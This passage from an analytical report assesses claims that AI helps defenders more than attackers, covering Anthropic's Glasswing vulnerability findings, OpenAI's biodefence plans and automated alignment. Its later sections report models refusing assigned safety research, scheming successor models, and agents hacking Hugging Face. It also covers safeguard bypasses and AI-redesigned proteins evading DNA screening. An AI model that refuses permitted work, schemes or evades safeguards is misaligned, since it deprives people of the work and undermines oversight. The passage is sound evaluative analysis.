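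By May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the rating. The model was therefore usually right that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of more than a quarter of those checked. Anthropic calculated that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that the 4,450 unchecked flaws were like the checked ones.

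Maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said the number was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many are overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real. That percentage includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that a maintainer will probably never fix because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic (2026) explains this on the public dashboard where it gives the figure, and says that the number of patches measures impact more reliably.

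The 94.2% also covers only findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that check. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was one project that received unchecked reports. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that Anthropic had sent him 45 reports, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. He had decided on 25 of the first 34, and judged that six of those 25 (24%) were real but of low severity and the other 19 were not vulnerabilities.

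Curl is an unusually hard test because people have already searched its code thoroughly. Suppose a scanner finds every real flaw in a project but also raises ten false alarms. In a neglected project with 90 flaws, 90% of its reports would be correct, compared with 23% in a project with only three flaws, even though the scanner works equally well in both. Stenberg's experience is compatible with the 94.2% figure, but it shows how much work unchecked reports can make for the maintainers of well-kept software.

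### 129,000 flaws and 217 fixes

In October Anthropic said Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws. A month later VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted 217 fixes. The two figures cover different software at different stages of repair.

| Figure | What it counts | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | Verified flaws, April to July, from a survey of some partners | Mainly partners' own |
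| 37,966 | Possible flaws, before anyone checks them | Open source |
| 5,087 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Open source |
| 629 | Reported flaws that maintainers have patched | Open source |
| 217 | Entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | Open source |

The figure of 129,000 flaws comes from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic called it an undercount and expected the real impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check either claim because they cannot see the survey answers or most of the flaws. The figure also does not show how many of the flaws the partners have fixed. Dividing 217 by 129,000 would not give a meaningful repair rate, because the 217 fixes are in other people's software.

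VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) took the 217 from a ledger in which Anthropic records flaws it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description of the flaw, so the flaw stays secret until Anthropic publishes the description. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. But the ledger had only 7,349 entries in November, so it can't show what became of most of the 37,966 possible flaws.

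On the same date, Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws, nearly three times as many as the ledger. Patrick Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* had noted a similar gap in June, when the ledger listed 27 fixes and Anthropic cited 88 published advisories. The ledger probably lags behind, which would make 629 the better estimate, although that figure is Anthropic's own count.

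Maintainers have fixed only a small share of the reported flaws. In the spring they had fixed 97 of 1,596 (6%), according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By November they had fixed 629 of 5,087 (12%), but the number still waiting for a fix had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic's models found these flaws, and an attacker with a similar model might find them too.

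According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry marked as a duplicate in the ledger repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. This weakens another of VulnCheck's criticisms, which took the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. The duplicates do show that the raw totals can count a flaw more than once.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been overstated. But by Mosk's count, attackers exploit about 1% of all published flaws within three months. At that rate, attackers would exploit about four of the 442 on average, and chance alone would produce two or fewer almost one time in five.

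Companies that can pay people to fix their own code have done better than volunteers. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Companies can also help with shared code. IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries (Gonzales, 2026, *IBM and Red Hat Fix 400+ Security Vulnerabilities*).

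### Did the model or the money find the flaws?

The number of flaws found would probably have risen in 2026 even with an older model, if someone had spent $100 million using it. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to work out how much of the rise was due to Mythos Preview itself.

Epoch looked separately at discovery, which means spotting a flaw in code, and exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The uncertainty was wide, from 3 to 13 months, but the improvement was clear.

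The evidence on discovering flaws was less clear, because no public benchmark was hard enough to tell the best models apart. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May was 262% above the 2025 average. Epoch noted that spending on the search had also jumped, and that the startup AISLE had got some small, freely available models to recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Similarly, after curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity.

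Epoch concluded that Mythos's main advantages for defenders were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws matter. Both help when people are too busy to check every report. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

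The clearest advance was therefore in a skill that attackers need. Defenders also use it, since a working attack proves that a flaw is real, but they still have to repair it.

### Mosk's comparison of firms

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, carried out the most thorough outside study so far. The study did not depend on Anthropic for data because it used public records, mainly the international list that gives each published flaw a standard number.

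The study covers 13 Glasswing firms: the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared the firms' disclosures in the six months before the launch with those in the six months after, then compared the change with that at firms without access. Access to the model is a plausible cause if disclosures double at the Glasswing firms and stay level elsewhere, but not if they double everywhere.

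| Outcome | Compared with | Change at Glasswing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 267 Chinese firms | Up about 120% |
| Flaws disclosed | 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May only | Up about 40% |
| Time to fix reported flaws | Other non-Chinese vendors | No slowdown found |
| Share exploited within a month | Chinese firms | Down about two-thirds |
| Number exploited within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | No change found |

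The Glasswing firms had each been publishing about 29 flaws a month, and the 120% increase amounts to roughly 36 more. High-impact flaws rose even faster, to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the extra flaws weren't trivial. The typical delay between registering a flaw and publishing it also fell, from 75 days to 22, which means the firms weren't just clearing out old reports.

Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, responded by turning to other companies' products. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. Mosk warns that part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. If the shift is real, it could spread some of the benefit to software that Glasswing did not cover.

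Mosk found that firms with access took no longer than before to fix flaws reported through one large disclosure programme, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But that programme publishes a flaw only once the vendor has fixed it, so the data leave out unfixed flaws, and the backlog could be large. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners said they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 firms.

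**Exploitation.** Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. For example, if firms publish 400 flaws a month and attackers use six, the share is 1.5%. If AI adds another 400 flaws that attackers ignore, the share halves to 0.75%, but customers suffer just as many attacks. Mosk gives this explanation for the fall but calls it suggestive rather than established because the study covers only 13 firms.

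Zero-days are flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them. If AI were helping defenders find flaws first, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. The Glasswing firms had about four a month both before and after the launch. Mosk points out that attackers had probably developed most of the 2026 zero-days before Glasswing began, so a fall could still come. The number of flaws with publicly available attack code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of flaws disclosed, so attackers have more material to work with, even if they haven't used much of it yet.

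### Are Chinese firms a fair comparison?

Mosk chose Chinese firms because Anthropic bars them from all its models, so they could not have joined Glasswing later, whereas some of the large non-Chinese firms may have joined in June. The Chinese firms also had good AI of their own, so the comparison measures what Mythos Preview adds to other AI tools, rather than the effect of having AI at all.

The two groups are very different, though. Before the launch, the average Chinese firm published about 0.6 flaws a month, and five firms, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, accounted for about two-thirds of the group's total. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what researchers may tell foreigners. These differences would not matter if the number of flaws published by each group would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.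 Mosk found no clear divergence between the groups in the months before the launch, no effect when the analysis used a pretend launch date a year earlier, and no sign that China had tightened its rules.

A more serious worry is that something other than Glasswing raised disclosures at large American companies that spring. Outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, also reported about three times as many flaws in the Glasswing firms' products as before. Only a third to two-fifths of the increase clearly came from the firms' own teams. Publicly available AI tools may explain some of the rest, so a comparison with Chinese firms could overstate Glasswing's effect.

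The 26 large non-Chinese firms, which include banks, chip makers and security companies, are a better comparison group here, and the increase relative to them was only about 40%. But Mosk had to stop that comparison in May. The effect relative to Chinese firms was also modest over the first two months of access, at about 27% and 68%, so the shorter period may explain much of the difference between the two comparisons. The true effect on disclosure is probably positive, but 120% is not a precise estimate.

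Adding Russian firms made almost no difference. Few of them publish flaws on the international list, and the nine in the sample contributed ten flaws in a year.

Chinese firms are a particularly poor comparison for exploitation because evidence that attackers have used a flaw in a Chinese product typically appears 175 days after publication, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms. Within three months, Mosk could count only eight exploited flaws at Chinese firms and 59 at Glasswing firms. The finding that the number of attacks didn't change therefore relies on the non-Chinese firms. The data could rule out a doubling in attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

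Mosk also could not see whether users installed the fixes, and Anthropic's dashboard does not show this either. Lohn and Jackson's data from the 2010s show that users were slow to install patches, and the Glasswing figures do not show that they have become much faster.

### Cyber ranges without defenders

Attackers' use of AI is harder to count, so governments test what attackers could do with it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges, on their own. In one range, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

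*UK’s Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn’t Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI models solved the institute's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, the first time it was used. The institute's own report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), describes the range as a hardened network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended.

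In a real company, staff or software might notice the intruder, disconnect a machine, change the passwords or call for help. A test in an empty range measures how often an attack succeeds when none of this happens. To judge whether AI favours attackers or defenders, a reviewer needs to know how often attacks succeed when both sides have it. Suppose attackers without AI break into 20% of defended networks. An AI that always succeeds in an empty range might break into 60% of networks whose defenders have the same AI, which would mean AI had helped attackers, or 5%, which would mean it had helped defenders. The range result would be the same in both cases.

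The result still has some bearing on the claim because it shows that hardening a network in advance, itself a kind of defence, may not be enough to keep these models out. The NCSC called it "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Tests of defence are rarer than tests of attack. In Epoch's review, only one benchmark, from Microsoft, was explicitly about defence. In it, a model reads reports about attackers and writes rules for detecting them. A fairer test of the balance between attack and defence would put an AI attacker and an AI defender in the same cyber range with equal budgets, then repeat the trial without the defender's AI.

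### Attacks on familiar weaknesses

When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, the surge in newly discovered flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI agents look for weaknesses in an organisation's internet-facing systems and try to exploit them one after another. Security testers first built such software to check their clients' defences. According to the agency's account, quoted by its technology chief Whitehouse (2026) in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, using common tools that gave them no new abilities. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.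 Some attackers ran the frameworks on cheap models that anyone can download, and others bought illegal access to commercial ones.

This is awkward for the optimistic claim because Glasswing searches for unknown flaws, while these attackers got in through weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. Finding new flaws does not protect an organisation that has not dealt with the old ones. The British evidence fits the argument in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that attackers are short of capacity rather than flaws to exploit.

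It also suggests that poorly resourced organisations will struggle most. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed (*Cyber chief*, 2026). A small hospital can benefit from Glasswing without joining it, since Microsoft's repairs reach every Windows user who installs them. But somebody at the hospital has to test and install the updates. If its only administrator could handle 30 updates a month and suppliers started sending 60, the backlog would grow by 30 a month, and each published fix also shows attackers where to look. Suppliers can ease this by combining hundreds of fixes into one update, as some now do, or by running the software themselves.

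The advantage Glasswing gives its members may not last long either. Mosk cites a finding by the UK institute that two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, comparable models would have become widely available between August and November 2026. By early November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

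### What a fair reviewer could conclude now

As of December 2026, a fair reviewer could accept that large software companies with the best AI find and publish many more flaws than before, without becoming slower at fixing the ones they publish. The evidence is less favourable for open-source software, where flaws are being found and reported faster than maintainers fix them, and the backlog is growing. There is too little evidence to say whether users install fixes any faster.

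Nobody has shown that defenders are getting ahead of attackers. The number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms has not clearly risen or fallen. AI-assisted attacks in Britain have risen, but that does not settle the matter, because they might have risen more without AI-assisted defences. The reviewer should call the claim unproven rather than false.

More months of data would help with some of this. If zero-days at the Glasswing firms fell by half, from four a month to two, there would be 12 over six months instead of 24. That gap is about twice the variation expected from chance (√36 = 6), so Mosk's six months of data would have been barely enough to detect the fall. If zero-days fell by a quarter, to three a month, a reviewer would need about 28 months of records before the change and another 28 after it. The totals would be 112 and 84, a gap that is again twice the chance variation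 (√196 = 14).

Anthropic could make its claim testable by predicting, for example, that zero-days in these firms' products will fall by half by the end of 2028. A second prediction should cover successful break-ins at hospitals, councils and small businesses, because the 13 firms could become much safer while organisations with overworked administrators became less safe.

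## The claim that AI will stop engineered pandemics

OpenAI has published the fullest recent case that AI can protect against engineered pandemics. In May 2026 it offered selected biodefence groups access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for biological research, and argued in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that the most advanced AI should "meaningfully advantage" defenders. A month later, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a plan to detect threats sooner, develop vaccines and drugs faster and manage crises better. OpenAI wants trusted partners to build these defences before "less responsible actors" can use similar AI to do harm.

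The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, which the British government publishes, calls using AI to detect pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs "likely a key mitigation strategy". *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), also lists AI as a way to make society more resilient to biological threats. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more guarded. An online essay, *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, quotes his view that biology has an asymmetry between attack and defence, and that it is "conceivable" that future technology could shift the balance towards defence.

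None of these statements gives a level of protection or a date. OpenAI wants people to judge its work by outcomes such as earlier warning and a faster scientific response, but does not say how much earlier or faster. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has a goal that is easier to measure, the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. OpenAI has given CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind to help.

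### Six links, and what a saved day is worth

Biodefence starts with the companies that sell synthetic DNA, which can screen orders and refuse dangerous ones. If an attacker gets past them, doctors and laboratories have to detect the outbreak. Scientists then have to design a vaccine or drug and test it in people, and manufacturers and health workers have to produce it and get it to patients. Unlike the layers of a missile shield, which could each catch what the previous one had missed, most of these steps cannot make up for a failure at another. Even if AI designs a vaccine quickly, the vaccine will not protect people unless it is also distributed.

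Suppose cases of a new disease double every seven days. Starting to distribute a vaccine d days sooner divides the number of cases at roll-out by

2^(d/7)

If an outbreak began with one person and cases doubled every seven days, it would reach 1,024 cases by day 70, about 390,000 by day 130 and about a million by day 140. If AI saved 10 days in design, cases at roll-out would fall by a factor of about 2.7. Saving 70 days in trials and manufacture would avoid ten doublings and reduce cases by a factor of about 1,000.

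This assumes unchecked growth, in which nobody isolates, avoids crowds or becomes immune. Real outbreaks can grow much more slowly. In May 2026 the World Health Organization declared an emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The country had more than 7,200 confirmed cases by 13 September, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026), and more than 12,100 by 30 November, or about 63 new cases a day. At that pace, a vaccine that stopped the outbreak immediately would prevent about 630 cases if it arrived 10 days sooner and 4,400 if it arrived 70 days sooner. The longer saving would prevent seven times as many cases, rather than hundreds of times as many. A reviewer therefore needs to know how fast a disease is spreading before judging how much a faster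 design would help.

### Screening orders for DNA

Screening software compares the DNA a customer orders with the genes of known dangerous organisms and toxins. AI can redesign a protein so that its gene no longer closely matches the known one, even though the protein may still work. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested whether the software detects such redesigned genes. The Microsoft-led team used freely available AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*.

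Thousands of variants went undetected. The team worked with the companies on a fix, and in a second trial the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reported. That figure covers only the variants that seemed most likely to work, while the thousands of misses came from the whole collection, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the fix improved detection. The variants were also computer predictions, and nobody knows how many of the proteins would be harmful.

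The study is good evidence that defenders can repair a weakness if they look for it before attackers do. It is weaker evidence that AI helps defenders more than attackers, because AI created the weakness and the companies closed it by updating their databases and adjusting their software. The fix also does not stop dangerous orders placed with suppliers that do not screen.

Harmful proteins that resemble nothing on the lists are harder to detect. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports a similar warning from America's standards agency. One of OpenAI's partners, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is building software that judges a sequence by what it would do rather than what it resembles. Its co-founder said the company was "excited to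 test" GPT-Rosalind for this, so the testing was still planned at the time of the statement.

Wittmann's team had to let other scientists check its work without helping anyone evade screening. It gave its sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that sorts them into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must say who they are and what they plan to do, and experts review each request. This is much better than withholding everything. However, Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the study, works for the organisation, so critics must request access from a body linked to the study.

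### From first cases to a vaccine

AI could help detect outbreaks by searching the genetic material in patient samples or sewage for unfamiliar germs, or by spotting odd patterns in medical records. Bengio and colleagues say only that research indicates AI may support early detection. A fair trial would have to count false alarms as well as days saved. A system that watches 1,000 clinics and wrongly flags one each day would produce about 365 false alarms a year, perhaps for one real outbreak. AI also cannot analyse samples that nobody collects. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that surveillance and case reporting in Congo were still too weak to support an effective vaccine roll-out.

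The evidence is stronger for design. According to allAfrica's *World's First AI-Designed Vaccine Explained* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge have tested in people a vaccine whose key component came entirely from AI. They hope it will protect against all known human coronavirus variants and related bat viruses, but a first trial in people cannot show that it does. AI may be less help with an unfamiliar engineered germ, because models are trained on the results of past experiments. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on about 200,000 protein shapes that scientists had already worked out in the laboratory.

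Design is often a short step in developing a vaccine. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved only those few days.

The Bundibugyo outbreak provides a more recent timetable. Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, give the early dates, and CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) gives the later ones.

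| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| WHO declares an international emergency | 12 days after it receives the first reports |
| CEPI awards vaccine contracts | Within two weeks |
| The Serum Institute of India makes enough vaccine substance for the first trials | 14 days of work |
| First volunteers receive a new vaccine | 80 days after the first reported case |
| A trial of effectiveness begins, using a vaccine for a related virus | October |
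| The first Bundibugyo vaccine enters that trial | 30 November, about 28 weeks after the declaration |
| Regulators approve a Bundibugyo vaccine | Not yet |

Reaching the first volunteers took more than twice as long in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, even though scientists had a head start on that vaccine. Lurie and Kelland attribute the improvement to vaccine technologies, laboratory networks and partnerships that CEPI had paid for in advance, and do not mention AI. GPT-Rosalind may have helped, but their account provides no evidence that it saved any days.

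A Bundibugyo vaccine took roughly four months to go from its first volunteers to a trial of effectiveness, longer than all the earlier steps together. The trial is also hard to hurry because it depends on people catching the disease. Researchers in Congo vaccinate people who have been in contact with patients and see who falls ill. If 2% of unvaccinated contacts fall ill, researchers have to follow 5,000 of them to observe 100 cases. AI can help choose where to enrol people, and CEPI is funding outbreak modelling partly for that purpose, but AI cannot make infections appear sooner.

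The Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses by the end of November, so manufacturing did not cause the delay to the Bundibugyo trial. Distribution also faces obstacles, and CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) asks governments to simplify approvals, settle who is liable for injuries and keep working with local communities. In August, CEPI needed $128 million in emergency funding to keep its programme on schedule. Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, said that even "the most compressed timelines" would miss the outbreak's earliest phase, according to *New Studies To Test Whether Existing Ebola Vaccines Can Generate Immune Responses* (2026).

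OpenAI accepts much of this. Its plan says that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinics and trust. This concession is sensible, but it means that most of the delay lies in steps where nobody has yet shown that AI saves much time.

### What the National Academies concluded

The most thorough outside review of AI in biology is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The Academies are private nonprofits that advise the American government on science. The Defense Department asked them how AI tools for biology could increase or reduce the risk of biological attack.

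A committee reviewed what existing tools could do, and judged separately whether AI could help someone make a toxin, make an existing germ more harmful or create an entirely new virus. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, the Academies' news release, summarises its findings:

| Harmful use | Could AI tools do it in March 2025? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Design a toxin | Yes | Harm would probably stay local |
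| Make an existing germ more harmful | Only to a limited extent | Too little data, and biology too complex to model well |
| Design a completely new virus | No | No known data to train such a tool |

The committee added that turning any design into a physical germ remained a significant barrier. It also concluded that AI could improve disease surveillance and speed up the development of vaccines and drugs. This supports the claim for those specific tasks, but it does not show that AI would stop a pandemic.

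The Defense Department and the National Academy of Sciences both helped fund the study, and the department chose its question. The department has an interest in biodefence research, which the committee urged it to keep funding, but it was not selling an AI model. The committee's members had ties to the field. Lynda Stuart, its co-chair, had run a University of Washington institute that develops AI for designing proteins. Experts with nothing at stake are hard to find, and the committee's unwelcome finding about toxins suggests that it was not simply promoting the technology.

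Because of newer models, the verdict's finding that no tool could design a new virus now needs qualification. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that researchers had used AI to generate the whole genome of a significantly modified virus, the first AI design on that scale. The virus infects bacteria rather than people, so it does not show that AI can design one that could cause a human pandemic.

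Lack of laboratory skill may also be becoming less of a barrier. Bengio and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares say in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) that automated laboratories can now do part of the design, build and test cycle. They also stress that the danger depends on who is using the AI, what materials they can get and which safeguards are in place, so a high test score is not a forecast of attacks.

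The committee had allowed for progress of this kind. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) explains that the committee preferred monitoring to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. The government should reassess the danger if a worrying dataset or ability appears, and the bacterial virus is a good reason to do so. Without a date and a description of what to watch for, the committee's verdict would have gone on reassuring people after such advances.

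### Does AI help attackers more?

Bengio and colleagues report that "one study suggests that offence is currently favoured" in biosecurity, and that AI may tilt the balance further. The study, published by the research institute RAND, is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology: Identifying and Describing High-Level Asymmetries* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and three co-authors. As the subtitle indicates, its evidence is a list of asymmetries, which can show which side has certain advantages but not how large they are or how much AI changes them. A single study of this kind is a reason for concern but is not conclusive.

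The comparison with software also suggests that attackers have the advantage in biology. A supplier can send one patch to millions of computers within hours, while health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time. Defenders must also show that a vaccine is safe before giving it to healthy people, a requirement attackers don't face. Attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

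OpenAI hopes to give defenders an advantage by restricting its strongest biological tools to trusted users. That will work only if attackers cannot get similar tools elsewhere, and many are already public. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3% had any safeguards. Another study rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Restrictions on access can also fail. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, including blocks on users in certain regions. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.

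Some defences avoid the asymmetry because they work against many germs. Cleaner indoor air and better masks can slow a new respiratory virus before anyone has identified it, and a drug effective against a whole family of viruses might be ready in advance. OpenAI includes air cleaning and masks in its plan. AI could help improve both, but their value depends mostly on whether governments and building owners install or stockpile them.

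Present evidence gives reason to doubt that AI favors defenders in biology. The evidence that it gives attackers a lasting advantage is also weak, because it comes from one general study and from tests of knowledge rather than from actual attacks.

### Tests short of a pandemic

Nobody can ethically release an engineered virus to see whether AI stops it, so, as with SDI, the first full trial of the defence would be a real attack. Even making such a virus for a test could break the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the results might help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, to measure how much AI helps people with laboratory work.

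Reviewers of biodefence can learn from natural outbreaks, which regularly test detection, vaccine development and distribution under real conditions. SDI's reviewers had no equivalent, because no natural event resembles a missile attack. But natural outbreaks don't involve an opponent who has chosen the germ to defeat existing vaccines or released it in several cities at once.

Exercises can simulate an opponent. OpenAI proposes using its models in simulated emergencies, with expert review and "clear measures of whether readiness improves". A fair exercise would give several teams the same outbreak, let half of them use AI, and compare how long each team took to identify the germ and how many of its decisions were wrong. The people who invent the outbreak should not work for OpenAI. Such an exercise could show that AI speeds up planning, but not that a factory would deliver on time.

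Screening of DNA orders is easier to test. With the authorities' permission, an independent body could place harmless orders that the software ought to flag, without telling the staff who handle them. If a supplier caught all of 300 such orders, a reviewer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of orders like them. The body should mix the test orders with ordinary ones to count false alarms, and include suppliers that have not volunteered. It should repeat the trial with fresh sequences whenever AI design tools improve. IDT, a DNA supplier, says the Wittmann study recommended similar continuous checks.

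A timed vaccine sprint would test whether AI speeds up the middle stages of a pandemic response, from vaccine design to an early safety trial. A referee would choose a virus that none of the teams had prepared for and reveal it on the first day. Some teams would use the best available AI and others would not, and the referee would record how long each step took. If the teams with AI finished their designs in 5 days instead of 15, but all the teams needed another 90 days to reach volunteers, AI would have cut the total from 105 days to 95. The test would need several rounds, since one team may be better than another with or without AI. A sprint could include manufacture and an early safety trial, but it could not measure how well the vaccine protects people unless the virus was already spreading.

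To test this claim, reviewers will have to rely on natural outbreaks, and they will need better records than those published so far from the Bundibugyo response. CEPI and its partners could log each use of AI, what it replaced and whether the result survived laboratory testing. They would have to start before the next emergency, because nobody could reconstruct those details afterwards. The Army, similarly, could not recover radar data that its Patriot batteries had not recorded.

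## The claim that AI will align AI

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. It planned to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, and then run it on a vast scale. A new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

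The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received the promised 20%. The deadline is July 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. If OpenAI misses the deadline, that will be only weak evidence against the idea, because OpenAI apparently never supplied the promised resources. SDI's defenders also blame its missed dates on resources it never received. OpenAI also never said how anyone would know the problems had been solved.

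The idea outlived the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, which has since published several experiments in which AI does alignment research.

### Research and supervision

AI could help with alignment by doing research, such as inventing a training method that makes models lie less. It could also supervise other AI, for example by reading code that a model has written before anyone runs it and blocking anything that looks like sabotage. People can spend weeks checking a research result before they use it, but a supervisor has to judge each action as it happens, and the system it is judging may be stronger than it is. Success at research is therefore only weak evidence that supervision will work.

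Relying on AI for either job makes sense only if AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes too dangerous to trust, people can check its work, and that work keeps pace as AI becomes more capable.

### Help before danger

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the plan might work. It starts with an AI agent that is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. Human researchers and that agent study how to align a slightly stronger successor, and estimate the chance that the successor is scheming. If the chance is low enough, the successor is deployed and helps to assess the next agent.

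The best reason to expect AI to succeed at aligning AI is that each step is small. An agent may be able to align a successor slightly more capable than itself even if it could not align one a hundred times more capable. But the plan requires a long run of correct assessments. If each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%. A single mistake could also corrupt later assessments, because a scheming agent that passed would help write them.

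The institute has tested whether current models can be trusted with this work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four leading models act as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed attempts to sabotage safety research. However, two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do the work. Refusal is much safer than sabotage because people notice it, but a model that refuses is not much use as a safety researcher.

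Useful systems can be dangerous in ways other than scheming. OpenAI's models were already doing valuable research when its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Models that recognise a test

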